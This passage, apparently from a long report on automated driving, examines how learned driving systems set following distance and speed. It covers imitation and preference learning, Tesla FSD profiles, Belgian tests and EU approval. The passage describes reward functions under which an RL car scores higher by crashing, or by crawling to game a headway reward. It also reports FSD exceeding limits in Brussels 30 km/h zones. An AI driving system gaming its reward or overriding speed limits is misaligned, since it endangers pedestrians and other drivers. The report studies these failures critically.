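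A system that learns by imitating human drivers also copies their bad habits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information*, recorded 100 drivers on a 40-kilometre stretch of Chinese highway and extracted 628 episodes of car following, each at least 30 seconds long. They labelled 183 episodes, or 29 per cent, aggressive. A network trained on all 628 would learn partly from aggressive driving.

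Deleting the aggressive episodes first solves the problem only if the label picks out tailgating. Under Chen and colleagues' first rule, an episode was aggressive if the driver exceeded 120 km/h or the time to collision fell below five seconds. A driver who stays half a second behind the vehicle ahead at a steady 108 km/h breaks neither limit, because the gap isn't closing. In later stages, an algorithm grouped similar episodes and four experts voted on the unclear ones. These stages might have caught such a driver, but the algorithm used only speed, acceleration and time to collision, so a steady tailgater could easily pass as moderate. Anyone who filters data to meet the British draft principle on law-abiding drivers would need to filter on headway as well.

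### Inferring the priorities behind the driving

In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward, a score that engineers define. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's driving and looks for the reward, or equivalently the cost function, that would make that driving the best choice.

The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and computes the best drive under them. It compares that drive with the person's on features such as average headway and harshness of braking. If the person kept a longer headway, it raises the weight on risk. It repeats this until the two drives match.

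The constructed cost function from the discussion of weights, cT + k·exp(−T/τ), also works in reverse. A driver who minimises it and keeps a headway of T must have a risk weight of

k = cτ·exp(T/τ)

The parameter τ sets how quickly risk falls as the headway grows, and c is the penalty for each second of headway. If τ is 0.5 seconds, a driver who keeps a headway of 1.5 seconds has a risk weight of about 10 times c.

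The weights are more useful than the headway because they also apply in situations the driver never demonstrated. If delay mattered twice as much, the same driver should follow about 0.35 seconds closer. A model trained only to imitate the driver on unhurried days could not predict this change.

Different cost functions can explain the same driving. If τ were 0.25 seconds, the 1.5-second headway would imply a risk weight of about 101 times c, and doubling c, the weight on delay, would shorten the headway by only 0.17 seconds. To find out which function is right, engineers need recordings of the driver in a hurry. They also have to choose the features, because traditional methods learn only the weights on a list written beforehand, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. If headway isn't on the list, these methods can't learn a weight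 for it. A neural network could learn its own features, but the result would be harder to inspect.

The method also treats how people drive as how they want to drive. If a driver who is thinking about work drifts to within a second of the vehicle ahead, the algorithm will infer that the driver gives risk a low weight, even though the driver hasn't decided that the risk is worth it.

### Asking people to choose between two drives

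Comparisons avoid this problem because people judge the driving instead of doing it. A participant watches or rides through two drives and picks one. The software assumes that each drive has a hidden value, V, and that people usually, but not always, pick the one with the higher value. A common formula, which STAGE also uses, gives the probability that someone picks drive A over drive B:

P(A over B) = exp(V(A)) / (exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B)))

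If the values are equal, the probability is one half. If A's value is higher by 1, it is 73 per cent.

Suppose V is w times the headway in seconds, minus the delay in minutes, so that w is the number of minutes a person would give up for one more second of headway. The software starts with equal probabilities for w being 0, 1 or 2. The person compares a drive with a one-second headway to a drive with a two-second headway that arrives a minute later, and picks the longer headway.

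| Possible weight, w | Probability before | Chance that such a person picks the longer headway | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 27% | 18% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 73% | 49% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, rescaled to total 100 per cent. One choice has raised the average estimate of w from 1 to 1.3. If the extra second of headway means a two-minute delay in the next pair, the estimate rises to 1.6 if the person still picks the longer headway and falls to 1.1 if they switch to the shorter one. After many such choices, the software can estimate w closely, although a real system would need a curve, because going from nine to ten seconds of headway is worth less than going from one to two.

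The estimate depends on the two drives differing only in the ways the formula covers. If the drive with the longer headway also braked more gently, the person might have chosen it for the braking, but the formula would count the choice as a preference for longer headway. Researchers can avoid this mistake by varying headway and braking separately across many pairs of drives.

### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

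Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning both assume that people want a car to drive the way they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of that assumption. They recruited 15 students, 12 of whom were aged 18 to 24. Each drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. In a second session, they rode parts of the route as passengers in four automated cars. One replayed their own driving, one replayed another participant's, one drove aggressively, and one drove defensively.

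The participants didn't know that any of the drives was their own. To keep them from recognizing their driving, the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out the wobble in the steering without altering the distances between cars. The participants rated each drive for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers gave each drive a defensiveness score, the average of several measurements. On the expressway, these included the mean distance and mean headway behind the vehicle ahead.

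People generally preferred a more defensive driving style than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task. Between 46 and 67 per cent, depending on the task, failed to recognise their own driving. The style they thought was theirs had a correlation of only 0.40 with their real style, where 1 is a perfect match, but 0.86 with the style they preferred. Basu and colleagues concluded that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

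The ratings could also mean that people assumed a drive was theirs because they liked it. The study can't distinguish this from the first explanation, that people like driving that resembles their own, because participants rated preference and similarity in the same interview. A company that designed its system by asking customers to describe their own driving would be relying on the first explanation.

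The preference for defensive driving was uneven too, and was clear on only two of the four tasks. One involved a slow vehicle ahead while another approached quickly in the next lane, and the other was a left turn at a junction. On a third task, where the vehicle ahead slowed down, several participants had driven more defensively than the defensive car, and the average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. One of them complained that the car left too much room, not knowing that the drive was a replay of their own.

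The study used only 15 students, four driving styles and a simulator that didn't move, so it can hardly settle the question. Its statistical test also treated each person's choice on each task as a separate observation, which tends to overstate the strength of a result. The defensiveness score combines distances with measures such as turning speed, so it doesn't show what headway the students wanted.

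Later tests support the finding that many people don't want a car that drives as they do, but the results differ on what people want instead. Schrum and colleagues put 24 people in a motion simulator. Each rode in a car that mimicked their driving, a more aggressive one, a more cautious one, and one that differed in other ways. More than a quarter preferred the cautious car to the mimic, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. Conscientious people tended to favour caution. People who said they liked driving fast tended to favour the aggressive car, whereas earlier work had found that aggressive drivers were especially keen on being driven defensively. Schrum and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. It drew many correlations from only 24 people, so some may be due to chance.

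*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) found that most participants preferred a passive style that adjusted to oncoming traffic, and only some preferred a car that drove as they did. The study examined position within the lane, so it supports Basu and colleagues' general point but not any particular headway.

Schrum and colleagues trained their system to recognise aggressiveness from people's answers to a questionnaire, which let them make a car more cautious by shifting its three style numbers in one direction. The shift lowered the car's speed, cut its lane changes and lengthened its headway when it pulled out to overtake. The most relevant result here is that it had no clear effect on the shortest distance the car kept from the vehicle ahead. They suggest that closeness was a poor sign of aggressiveness because anyone who disliked following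 could overtake on a quiet two-lane road. Whatever the reason, passengers who asked this system for a more cautious car would have got a slower one that could come just as close to the vehicle ahead.

### Matching a driver with Drive My Way

More recent systems learn from camera images as well as measured distances. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and written instructions into driving actions. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background and habits and drove 20 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. The researchers trained one network to summarise the questionnaires and another to summarise the driving, so that the two summaries matched for the same person and differed between people. After training, the system could estimate someone's driving style from a questionnaire alone.

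Through reinforcement learning, the model then learned to adjust its speed and steering towards that style, earning more reward the closer its actions came to the person's. A second reward, a weighted sum of scores for safety, efficiency and comfort, taught it to follow instructions such as "I'm late for work". A large language model proposed the weights for each instruction, and experts reviewed them.

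Wang and colleagues reported the average distance to the vehicle ahead in metres. The last column below is that distance divided by the average speed, which gives only a rough headway because an average over a whole journey includes times when the nearest vehicle was far away. SimLingo is the model they started from.

| System and instruction | Distance ahead | Speed | Distance divided by speed |
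|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, aggressive | 26.0 m | 7.7 m/s | 3.4 s |
| SimLingo, conservative | 29.1 m | 7.2 m/s | 4.0 s |
| Drive My Way, aggressive | 26.4 m | 7.7 m/s | 3.4 s |
| Drive My Way, conservative | 30.1 m | 6.2 m/s | 4.9 s |

Changing the instruction changed the following distance by 3.7 metres in Drive My Way and by 3.1 metres in the original model, so the extra training hardly changed the instruction's effect on distance. It mostly taught the car to slow down when someone asked for caution. Slowing down lengthens the headway in seconds, but these averages don't show how the instruction affects headway at a fixed speed, which a tester would want to know.

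The effect of an instruction to drive aggressively varied between drivers. In the emergency-braking scenarios, it cut one driver's distance from 18.9 to 17.1 metres and raised the speed from 8.1 to 9.6 m/s. The benchmark's overall driving score fell from 95 to 84 for that driver, but by only one or two points for the other three in the comparison.

The safety part of the reward doesn't penalize tailgating at a steady speed. It gives the car the maximum score whenever the time to collision is above a threshold. An aggressive instruction lowers that threshold, but when the gap isn't closing, the time to collision stays above it under any instruction.

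The researchers sorted the 30 people into groups by driving style and tested whether the model's driving fell into the right person's group. It did so on 92 per cent of routes (11 of 12) for two people the model had trained on, and on 83 per cent (10 of 12) for two it had never seen. The 12 routes comprised three in each of four types of scenario. Ten evaluators also compared the model's driving with the real person's and rated the similarity at about 8 out of 10. These are good results for imitation, but Basu and colleagues' participants often preferred driving unlike their own. The tests were also all in simulation.

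### A slider for aggressiveness in STAGE

STAGE replaces instructions with a slider that the user sets from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive). Liu and colleagues argue that "drive a bit faster" is too vague for a vehicle and that driving style is a matter of degree. Their network learns to imitate recorded drives while a separate part learns to rate how aggressive each action is. The network then produces the kind of action that drivers took at the rating the user chose.

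The ratings come from pairwise comparisons, using the formula above with V as aggressiveness. Human judgements were too expensive to collect, so the researchers wrote rules to decide which of two actions was more aggressive. Higher speed and harder throttle add to an action's score. If the nearest vehicle is within 20 metres, closeness to it and straying from the lane also add to the score.

Twenty metres is a two-second headway at 10 m/s but only 0.67 seconds at 30 m/s. On a motorway, the rules therefore don't count a car 27 metres behind the leader, where German fines begin, as closer than one 90 metres behind. The slider might still affect following distance there if the drivers who went faster also followed more closely, but the comparisons don't train it to do so.

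Liu and colleagues showed example scenes in which the car waited behind slower traffic at low settings and overtook at high ones. They measured how far it drove safely and how heavily it used the throttle and brake, but they didn't report a following distance at any setting. When they fed the style ratings of a human drive into STAGE, the resulting drive earned similar ratings, and the match was closer than with a rival system that had only three styles. But STAGE's own rating module assigned the ratings, so the test is better evidence of consistency than of whether people would agree.

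The researchers acknowledge that the same slider value can seem aggressive in one scene and timid in another. It might produce full acceleration from a standstill but a slow turn at a junction, so users may have to keep adjusting it. A cautious disposition has to hold across situations, so this is a more serious limitation than the missing distances, which anyone with the published code could measure.

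### Too few close calls

Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few of the emergency stops that a following distance protects against. Chen and colleagues' 100 drivers covered about 4,000 kilometres between them. If a driver met an emergency stop by the vehicle ahead once every 10,000 kilometres (a figure chosen only for illustration), there would be a two-in-three chance that the whole recording contained none. Even one such stop would last only a few seconds out of several hours of data, so a network could respond to it wrongly and still do very well in training.

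The missing crashes also distort what the software infers about short gaps. Nearly everyone who follows half a second behind another vehicle on a given day gets home safely, so in the data a short gap appears to save a little time and do no harm. Neither imitation nor inverse reinforcement learning can discover the danger from such data. Human comparisons of drives can't reveal it either, unless they include a drive in which the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

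Simulators help by making dangerous situations common. Wang and colleagues' scenarios include cars that cut in and pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles, and Liu and colleagues told their drivers to vary their driving style. However, people in a simulator can't get hurt, so they may treat it like a game and follow more closely or brake later than they would on the road.

With reinforcement learning, software can also practise on its own in a simulator, where it can crash as often as it needs to. This removes the shortage of close calls, but it makes the learned behaviour depend entirely on the reward.

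### Rewards that permit unsafe trades

Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for automated driving and looked closely at ten. For nine of those, they could calculate the reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. In seven of the nine, the car that crashed received the higher reward.

A designer can easily write a reward that accidentally ranks crashing above staying parked. Suppose a car earns one point per kilometre and loses three for a crash. On a ten-kilometre trip, crashing halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, while staying parked earns none. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers the crash's score to −95, but the reward still isn't safe. A car that completes an average of 9.5 trips for every such crash earns 9.5 × 10 = 95 points from them, which brings its total to zero, the same as staying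 parked. That is one crash per 100 kilometres, and the reward favours driving over staying parked for any car that crashes less often.

Knox and colleagues used this kind of calculation as a second test, asking how often a car could crash before not driving at all would score higher. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, it could crash about 2,000 times as often as they estimated for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine functions came from a racing game, but neither point could account for a gap of that size.

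Researchers use small crash penalties because, if the penalty is too large, a car that still drives badly learns that its best option is not to move, and it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car gets better. But they found that all eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may fail in conditions that nobody tried, which for a following car could well include rain or an emergency stop.

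They also warn against rewarding a behaviour when the goal is an outcome, and one of their examples is a reward for keeping away from other vehicles. A car that earned points for every metre of headway might crawl along a motorway to let the traffic ahead get further away. The warning is sound, but it is hard to apply to headway. Crashes are so rare that a car needs a more frequent signal to learn from, and a short gap is arguably bad in itself, since being tailgated is unpleasant even when nothing happens. A reward that rises up to a sensible headway and then levels off would avoid the crawling.

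The same tests apply to rewards that software has learned from people. Knox and colleagues see no way to verify a learned reward fully without already knowing the right one, so simple checks are useful. One version of Drive My Way used fixed weights of 0.35 for safety, 0.35 for efficiency and 0.30 for comfort. Suppose the vehicle ahead slows and the time to collision drops below the threshold. A car that continues smoothly at its preferred speed loses the safety score but keeps the other two, for a total of 0.65. A car that brakes hard enough to restore the margin gets 0.35 for safety, nothing for comfort, and what remains of its efficiency score at the lower speed. If braking lowers the efficiency score by more than a seventh, continuing scores higher at that moment.

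The car that carries on would keep losing the safety score, so training over a longer stretch might correct the error. This version also completed more benchmark routes successfully than the model it started from. The calculation still identifies a case worth testing, and it takes a few minutes with the published weights.

### What raters can't see or feel

Passengers notice acceleration, braking and swerving, but at a steady speed a headway of 0.9 seconds feels the same as one of two seconds, and someone reading a phone may not see the difference either. If raters can't tell two such drives apart, about half will pick each one. The comparison formula then gives headway a weight of zero, just as it would if raters had considered the longer gap and decided it didn't matter.

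Raters may also penalise a car for things that do little harm. Knox and colleagues describe the fear passengers feel when a driver brakes later than they would, even if the driver has seen the hazard and has plenty of room to stop. A car trained on passengers' ratings would learn to brake early and gently, which is part of a cautious disposition and also benefits the driver behind. But a car that brakes early for hazards it anticipates can still leave too short a gap to stop for an unexpected one.

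Video makes the problem worse, because a clip in which the leader never brakes hard can't show whether the gap was long enough. Wang and colleagues had five evaluators score the driving in short clips for how well it followed the instruction, how smooth and efficient it was, and how safe it looked. Researchers could instead show each gap twice, once in normal traffic and once with the leader making an emergency stop, so that raters see what the extra distance is for. The choice of how hard the leader brakes in the second clip would influence the ratings, much as the same assumption influences the safe-distance formula.

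None of these studies asked the people in the vehicle ahead, whose view through the rear window is quite different. Researchers could seat some raters in that vehicle and include their choices alongside the passengers', but someone would again have to decide how much weight to give each group.

A safe-distance rule can limit learned preferences just as it limits hand-set weights, so that neither imitation nor passenger feedback can bring the car closer than the minimum in steady following. Above the minimum, if raters feel no difference between two gaps, their ratings give engineers no reason to prefer the shorter one, and the people in the vehicle ahead would presumably choose the longer.

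## Letting the driver choose how cautious the system is

A system that learns a driver's style has to infer what the driver wants. Carmakers can also let the driver choose directly, and for decades they have provided a button that sets the following distance. Some newer systems instead offer a driving profile, which changes several behaviours together, and the driver may not know whether following distance is one of them.

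### The distance button

Adaptive cruise control usually offers three to five distance settings, from about one second to about two and a half. The international standard ISO 15622 requires every setting to be at least 0.8 seconds, which is 24 metres at 30 m/s, and at least one to be between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. German fines begin at 0.9 seconds, so a car could meet the standard and still offer a setting short enough for its driver to be fined.

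The shortest setting relies heavily on the person supervising, because cruise control normally brakes only moderately and leaves an emergency stop to the driver or to automatic emergency braking. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the leader brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. Half a second after the leader starts braking, the cruise control brakes at 3.5 m/s². The driver reacts 1.6 seconds after the leader starts braking, and also brakes at 6 m/s². With the gap set to 0.8 seconds, the car hits the leader at a relative speed of about 21 km/h, unless automatic emergency braking acts sooner. With a gap of 1.5 seconds, it stops 17 metres behind the leader.

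Many drivers choose short following gaps. In the late 1990s, the University of Michigan lent 108 people cars with gap settings of about 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0 seconds. Younger drivers tended to choose the shortest and older drivers the longest. In a later study at the University of California, Berkeley, 16 drivers spent about half their following time at 1.1 seconds, the shortest of three settings. They then drove a version that received data by radio from the car ahead and offered gaps of 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, and they chose the 0.6-second gap more than half the time. This suggests that the gap people choose depends a good deal on which gaps the manufacturer offers, though 16 people are too few to settle the question, and they may have chosen the shorter gap because they trusted the radio link.

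### What Tesla's profiles change

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes on most kinds of road while the driver watches. In North America, it has five profiles, which determine how fast the car drives and how often it changes lanes to go faster, according to the owner's manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. In *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, the technology columnist Magid described trying four of the five in his own car.

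| Profile | Tesla's description | Speeds Magid saw |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | Within the limit |
| Chill | Slower lanes, minimal lane changes | A couple of mph over |
| Standard | Normal speed, adjusted to the flow of traffic | 5 to 10 mph over in town, about 70 mph in a 65 zone |
| Hurry | Faster, more frequent lane changes | 75 mph in a 65 zone |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more lane changes | Not tried |

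In Standard, the car passed a school at 30 mph while its own screen showed a limit of 20. (Magid had checked that no children were about.)

None of Tesla's descriptions mentions following distance. The manual states only that the system slows down to maintain an "appropriate" distance from the vehicle ahead. The release notes for version 14.1.4, which the vehicle-data service Tessie reproduces in *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025), describe Sloth and Mad Max by their speed and lane choice.

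An older set of Tesla profiles, called Chill, Average and Assertive, did include following distance. InsideEVs quoted Tesla's description of Chill as having a larger following distance, and Gizmodo Australia reported that Assertive had a smaller one. A driver who chose between those profiles knew that the choice affected the people ahead.

The current profiles might still change the gap without Tesla mentioning it. FSD relies on neural networks, which could have learned shorter gaps along with faster driving. A higher desired speed can also shorten the gap indirectly, as it does in the Intelligent Driver Model. As far as outsiders know, Tesla doesn't use that model, so finding out would require following the same car at the same speed in each profile and measuring the gap. Nearly all the published evidence about the profiles concerns speed and lane changes, and no published source assures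 owners that Sloth leaves more room for the vehicle ahead.

### When owners lost the speed cap

Until version 14, owners could also set a maximum speed. An earlier edition of Tesla's manual lists a "Max Speed Offset", a percentage above the detected limit, alongside three profiles. Magid used the scroll wheel on the steering wheel to raise or lower the speed as he drove.

Accounts differ on when this control disappeared. According to the release notes for version 14.1, which Electrek (2025) published on 7 October 2025, the wheel now changes the profile "rather than your precise max speed offset selection". The first cars to receive the update lost the control then. Others followed over the next weeks, and Tessie dates its copy of the 14.1.4 notes to 23 November. Articles from the following summer can make the removal look much more recent. In August 2026, for instance, TechRadar's *'I wasn't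 driving. I had Autopilot on'* reported on speeding tickets and unhappy owners after police in Colorado stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone.

The removal also didn't apply to every car. Tesla's August 2026 manual for older cars still lists the offset. On an owners' forum, a Cybertruck driver posting as browncowboy described a way to cap the speed that still worked in version 14, though the cap could be no lower than 50 mph. He wanted it for snow, freezing rain and winding canyon roads, where he would have liked the car to go slower than it did.

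Tesla removed the maximum speed setting on purpose. Magid quotes Phil Duan, a Tesla software engineer, who wrote in 2024 that in FSD "almost all user inputs are considered errors", and later that the maximum speed was "still too complicated, so we deleted it altogether". In August 2026, according to Teslarati, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called maximum speed control "an anti pattern" and said the company was working on learning users' implied preferences. Learning following distance this way would bring back the problems of learned styles, and a driver could end up with a short gap without asking for one.

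### The European version and the Belgian tests

European owners don't get the five profiles. Just Auto reported that Tesla offers them two other settings, Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed. Tesla's manual for that version describes Speed Offset as a fixed percentage above the detected speed limit, and says Contextual Max Speed lets the car adjust its maximum speed to its surroundings. Tesla doesn't mention the gap to the vehicle ahead in either description.

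Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested this version in and around Brussels and published its findings on 24 September 2026 in *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse*. The tests ran from 20 to 22 July, according to The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*, and covered about 400 kilometres. The group concentrated on streets with limits of 20 or 30 km/h.

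The car exceeded the limit on 55 per cent of the 30 km/h stretches tested in the Brussels region, and averaged 44 km/h where it did so. The group cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is almost six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h. In residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, the car went too fast in 42 per cent of cases. It also showed its driver the wrong limit in most of the 30 km/h zones, often 50 km/h just after it had read the 30 sign correctly. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, reports that the display was wrong in 90 per cent of these zones.

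The findings on cycle streets are the closest to car following. Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists on these streets, so a car behind a cyclist has to wait. The test car repeatedly tried to overtake, and the supervising driver had to stop it several times. Yet Johanna.be also found the car generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way without needing to, so it would have seemed careful to someone who watched it only at crossings.

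The test was small, covering three days with one system in one area, and the testers belong to an advocacy group. But they published video clips, and anyone with the same car could repeat the drives. In its reply to Reuters, the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD, didn't dispute the figures. The ministry's spokesman called FSD a "learning system" and said that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible", according to The Straits Times' *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). Neither Tesla nor the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, responded to Reuters.

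In November 2026, RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the maximum margin drivers can set above the speed limit from 50 to 10 per cent, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). In a 30 km/h zone, that lowers the maximum speed from 45 km/h to 33. But the cap doesn't help enough if the system uses the wrong limit. If it takes the limit to be 50 km/h, a 10 per cent margin still allows 55.

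### Regulators and the European vote

The US road-safety regulator opened an investigation in October 2025 into reports of FSD cars running red lights and breaking other traffic laws. It was also looking into Mad Max when Magid wrote his column. The red-light investigation was still open in June 2026, according to *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels. A second investigation, into whether the system fails to warn drivers when its cameras can't see well, was also open. It has some bearing on following distance, because a driver who gets no warning has no reason to ask for more room.

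In Europe, UN Regulation 171, on driver control assistance systems, sets the rules for such systems. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, explains that current rules allow systems that steer while the driver's hands stay on the wheel, and hands-off systems on motorways. Tesla's FSD goes further, working hands-off on other roads and adapting its speed to traffic. In April 2026, ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) said that FSD seemed to go beyond even the next set of amendments to Regulation 171. ETSC already considered those amendments too permissive about hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the system starts by itself.

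RDW approved FSD provisionally that month under an EU exemption for new technology. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 18 months of assessment and testing. RDW considers the system at least as safe as other driver assistance systems because the car monitors its driver continuously and strictly. About a dozen countries followed.

ETSC called for a delay to the EU-wide decision. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it objected that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in every European city based on one country's approval. Its later letter to ministers added that independent research had found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond what the crash-avoidance technology already compulsory in the EU provides, and that the system was designed to let drivers set it to exceed the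 speed limit.

Tesla's own evidence is inconclusive. Its *Article 39*, an online dashboard that shares its name with the legal exemption, includes tests on fixed routes in six European cities. The company acknowledges there that drivers choose when to switch FSD on, which could distort comparisons with manual driving. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* summarises other weaknesses that Reuters found. Tesla compared FSD cars driven by its own engineers with ordinary owners' cars. It had too few FSD miles to compare crash rates, so it used signs such as hard braking and horn use instead. Hard braking can indicate that a car was following too closely, but it can also prevent a crash, so a record of headways would be easier to interpret.

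National authorities disagree about how much the driver's settings matter. Estonia and Denmark, which both approved FSD, point out that drivers remain responsible for their speed. The Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against approval unless the speed offset was removed, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). The agency argued that letting automated systems systematically exceed speed limits "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits".

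At the beginning of December 2026, the EU had still not decided whether to approve the system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The German site ecomento reported in *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026) that the committee of national officials had met twice without voting, and that the European Commission had then moved its next meeting from 1 to 15 December. On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) described a vote on the 15th as possible. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. A refusal would cancel the national approvals.

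### Why drivers should have a choice

Some participants in Schrum and colleagues' study wanted a more cautious car and others a more aggressive one, so no single following gap would be comfortable for everybody. A passenger who feels the car is too close will probably not trust it for long, even if its brakes make the gap safe.

People who dislike how a system drives also stop using it or interfere with it. In an opinion piece, Electrek (2026) complained about the loss of the speed offset, and its writer said he would keep FSD for the highway and drive side streets himself. Interfering can be worse than switching the system off. Tesla warns in its European manual that pressing the accelerator while FSD is active may compromise its ability to keep a safe following distance, and that the car may not brake for obstacles. A driver who presses the accelerator to shorten a gap that feels too long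 could therefore be in more danger than one who had chosen a slightly shorter setting.

Electrek's main argument is that the law holds the driver responsible for the speed, so it is only fair to let the driver set it. That seems right, and it applies to distance as well. If a court can convict a supervising driver of following too closely, the driver needs some way to lengthen the gap without taking over. But this argument supports precise controls, which the profiles don't provide. A driver who wants a three-second gap at the normal speed of traffic can't get it by choosing between Sloth and Hurry.

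### Who else is at risk

A driver who chooses a one-second headway also puts the people ahead at risk, and they can't see or change the setting. This is the main argument against free choice, and saying that drivers remain responsible doesn't answer it. Responsibility determines who pays the fine or damages after a crash. It protects the people ahead only if it leads drivers to choose longer gaps, and existing fines haven't stopped people from tailgating. The appeal to responsibility is even weaker when the car gives the driver wrong information, as the test car in Brussels did about the speed limit.

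With a distance button, the manufacturer shares in a choice that drivers have always made themselves, without asking the people in front. The manufacturer decides which gaps to offer, names them and sells the same options to a great many people. If it includes a 0.8-second setting, it has judged that distance acceptable for anyone who wants it. Giving a speed setting a name like Mad Max similarly presents a higher risk to other people as a matter of taste.

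The objection applies mainly to choices to be less cautious. Lengthening the gap from two seconds to three slightly delays the people behind but adds no danger for the people in front, whereas shortening it to one second puts the people in front in more danger to save one second. Tesla's removal of the speed cap is therefore hard to defend as a safety measure. It stopped owners from setting a high speed of their own, but they can still choose Hurry or Mad Max, and drivers who wanted to go more slowly in the snow lost a way to do so.

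### A minimum gap with free choice above it

The obvious compromise is to let drivers choose any setting above a fixed minimum. Cruise control already works this way, with a minimum following gap of 0.8 seconds, and so does the reduced speed margin in Europe. This gives drivers most of what they want from choice, but how well it protects other people depends on where the minimum is set.

A minimum gap of 0.8 seconds is too short to protect the people ahead. At 30 m/s, it leaves 15 metres less than the safe-distance formula requires in its middle case. With the wet-road values, the formula requires 2.1 seconds, so if a driver has chosen 1.5 seconds for dry weather, the system should increase the gap until the road dries. UN Regulation 157 already sets minimum distances for automated lane keeping at low speeds, and regulators could in principle set a similar table for driver assistance, with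 separate values for wet roads.

Speed needs its own limit, separate from any rule about headway. A car that keeps two seconds behind the vehicle ahead at 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone satisfies such a rule, but if a child runs out, its braking distance is 2.25 times what it would be at 30 km/h.

A high minimum gap might backfire if it led people to switch the system off and follow more closely themselves. Under the constructed risk formula used earlier, every extra half-second of headway cuts the risk to 37 per cent of its previous level. Suppose that people follow at one second when they drive themselves, and that everyone who uses the system picks the shortest gap it allows. If 90 per cent of drivers use a system with a 1.3-second minimum, then raising the minimum to two seconds lowers the total risk as long as at least 47 per cent of drivers keep using it. The worst tailgaters would probably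 be the first to switch it off, which would raise that figure. Even so, a manufacturer who claims that a longer minimum would drive customers away should have to show that very many would stop using the system.

The default matters as well as the minimum, because some people never change it. Sloth is the default in the current American manual, and Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) presents this as a deliberate choice for newcomers. But once a driver picks another profile, the car keeps it for later journeys. Someone who selects Hurry to catch a flight will set off in Hurry again on the way home, even though they no longer need to rush. If the car returned to the default at the start of each journey, that driver would only have to turn the scroll wheel once when they were in a hurry.

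## How other drivers respond to a cautious vehicle

A driver who chooses a long following distance may not be able to maintain it. Other drivers can change lanes into the gap, and when the car drops back to reopen it, the drivers behind have to slow down. How much a longer gap protects anyone therefore depends partly on how other drivers respond.

### When another driver takes the gap

A car that leaves a long gap can temporarily end up with a shorter one than a less cautious car, because other drivers may move into the space. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s follows at 60 metres, or two seconds. If a five-metre car moves into the middle of that gap, the following car is left with 27.5 metres, a headway of 0.9 seconds. A car following at 36 metres would probably keep its whole gap, because few drivers would squeeze into a space that left them about 15 metres at each end.

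To restore a 60-metre gap, the cautious vehicle must drive more slowly than the car that moved in ahead until it has fallen back 32.5 metres. The driver behind has to slow down too. If that driver slows by the same amount after a delay, the gap behind the cautious vehicle shrinks by the drop in speed multiplied by the delay. The table uses a delay of 1.6 seconds and leaves out the time spent changing speed.

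| Drop in speed | Time to restore the gap | Distance lost by the driver behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 33 s | 1.6 m |
| 3 m/s | 11 s | 4.8 m |
| 6 m/s | 5 s | 9.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 3 s | 16 m |

A driver following at 27 metres can easily spare 1.6 metres, but 16 metres is more than half the gap. Restoring the distance ahead quickly therefore shifts some of the danger from the front of the car to the back. If the car restores it slowly, by driving 1 m/s slower than the newcomer, it stays below the 39-metre minimum of the safe-distance formula's middle case for about 12 seconds. Restoring the distance slowly is usually better if the newcomer is driving steadily, but worse if traffic ahead of the newcomer is already braking.

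### Cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars

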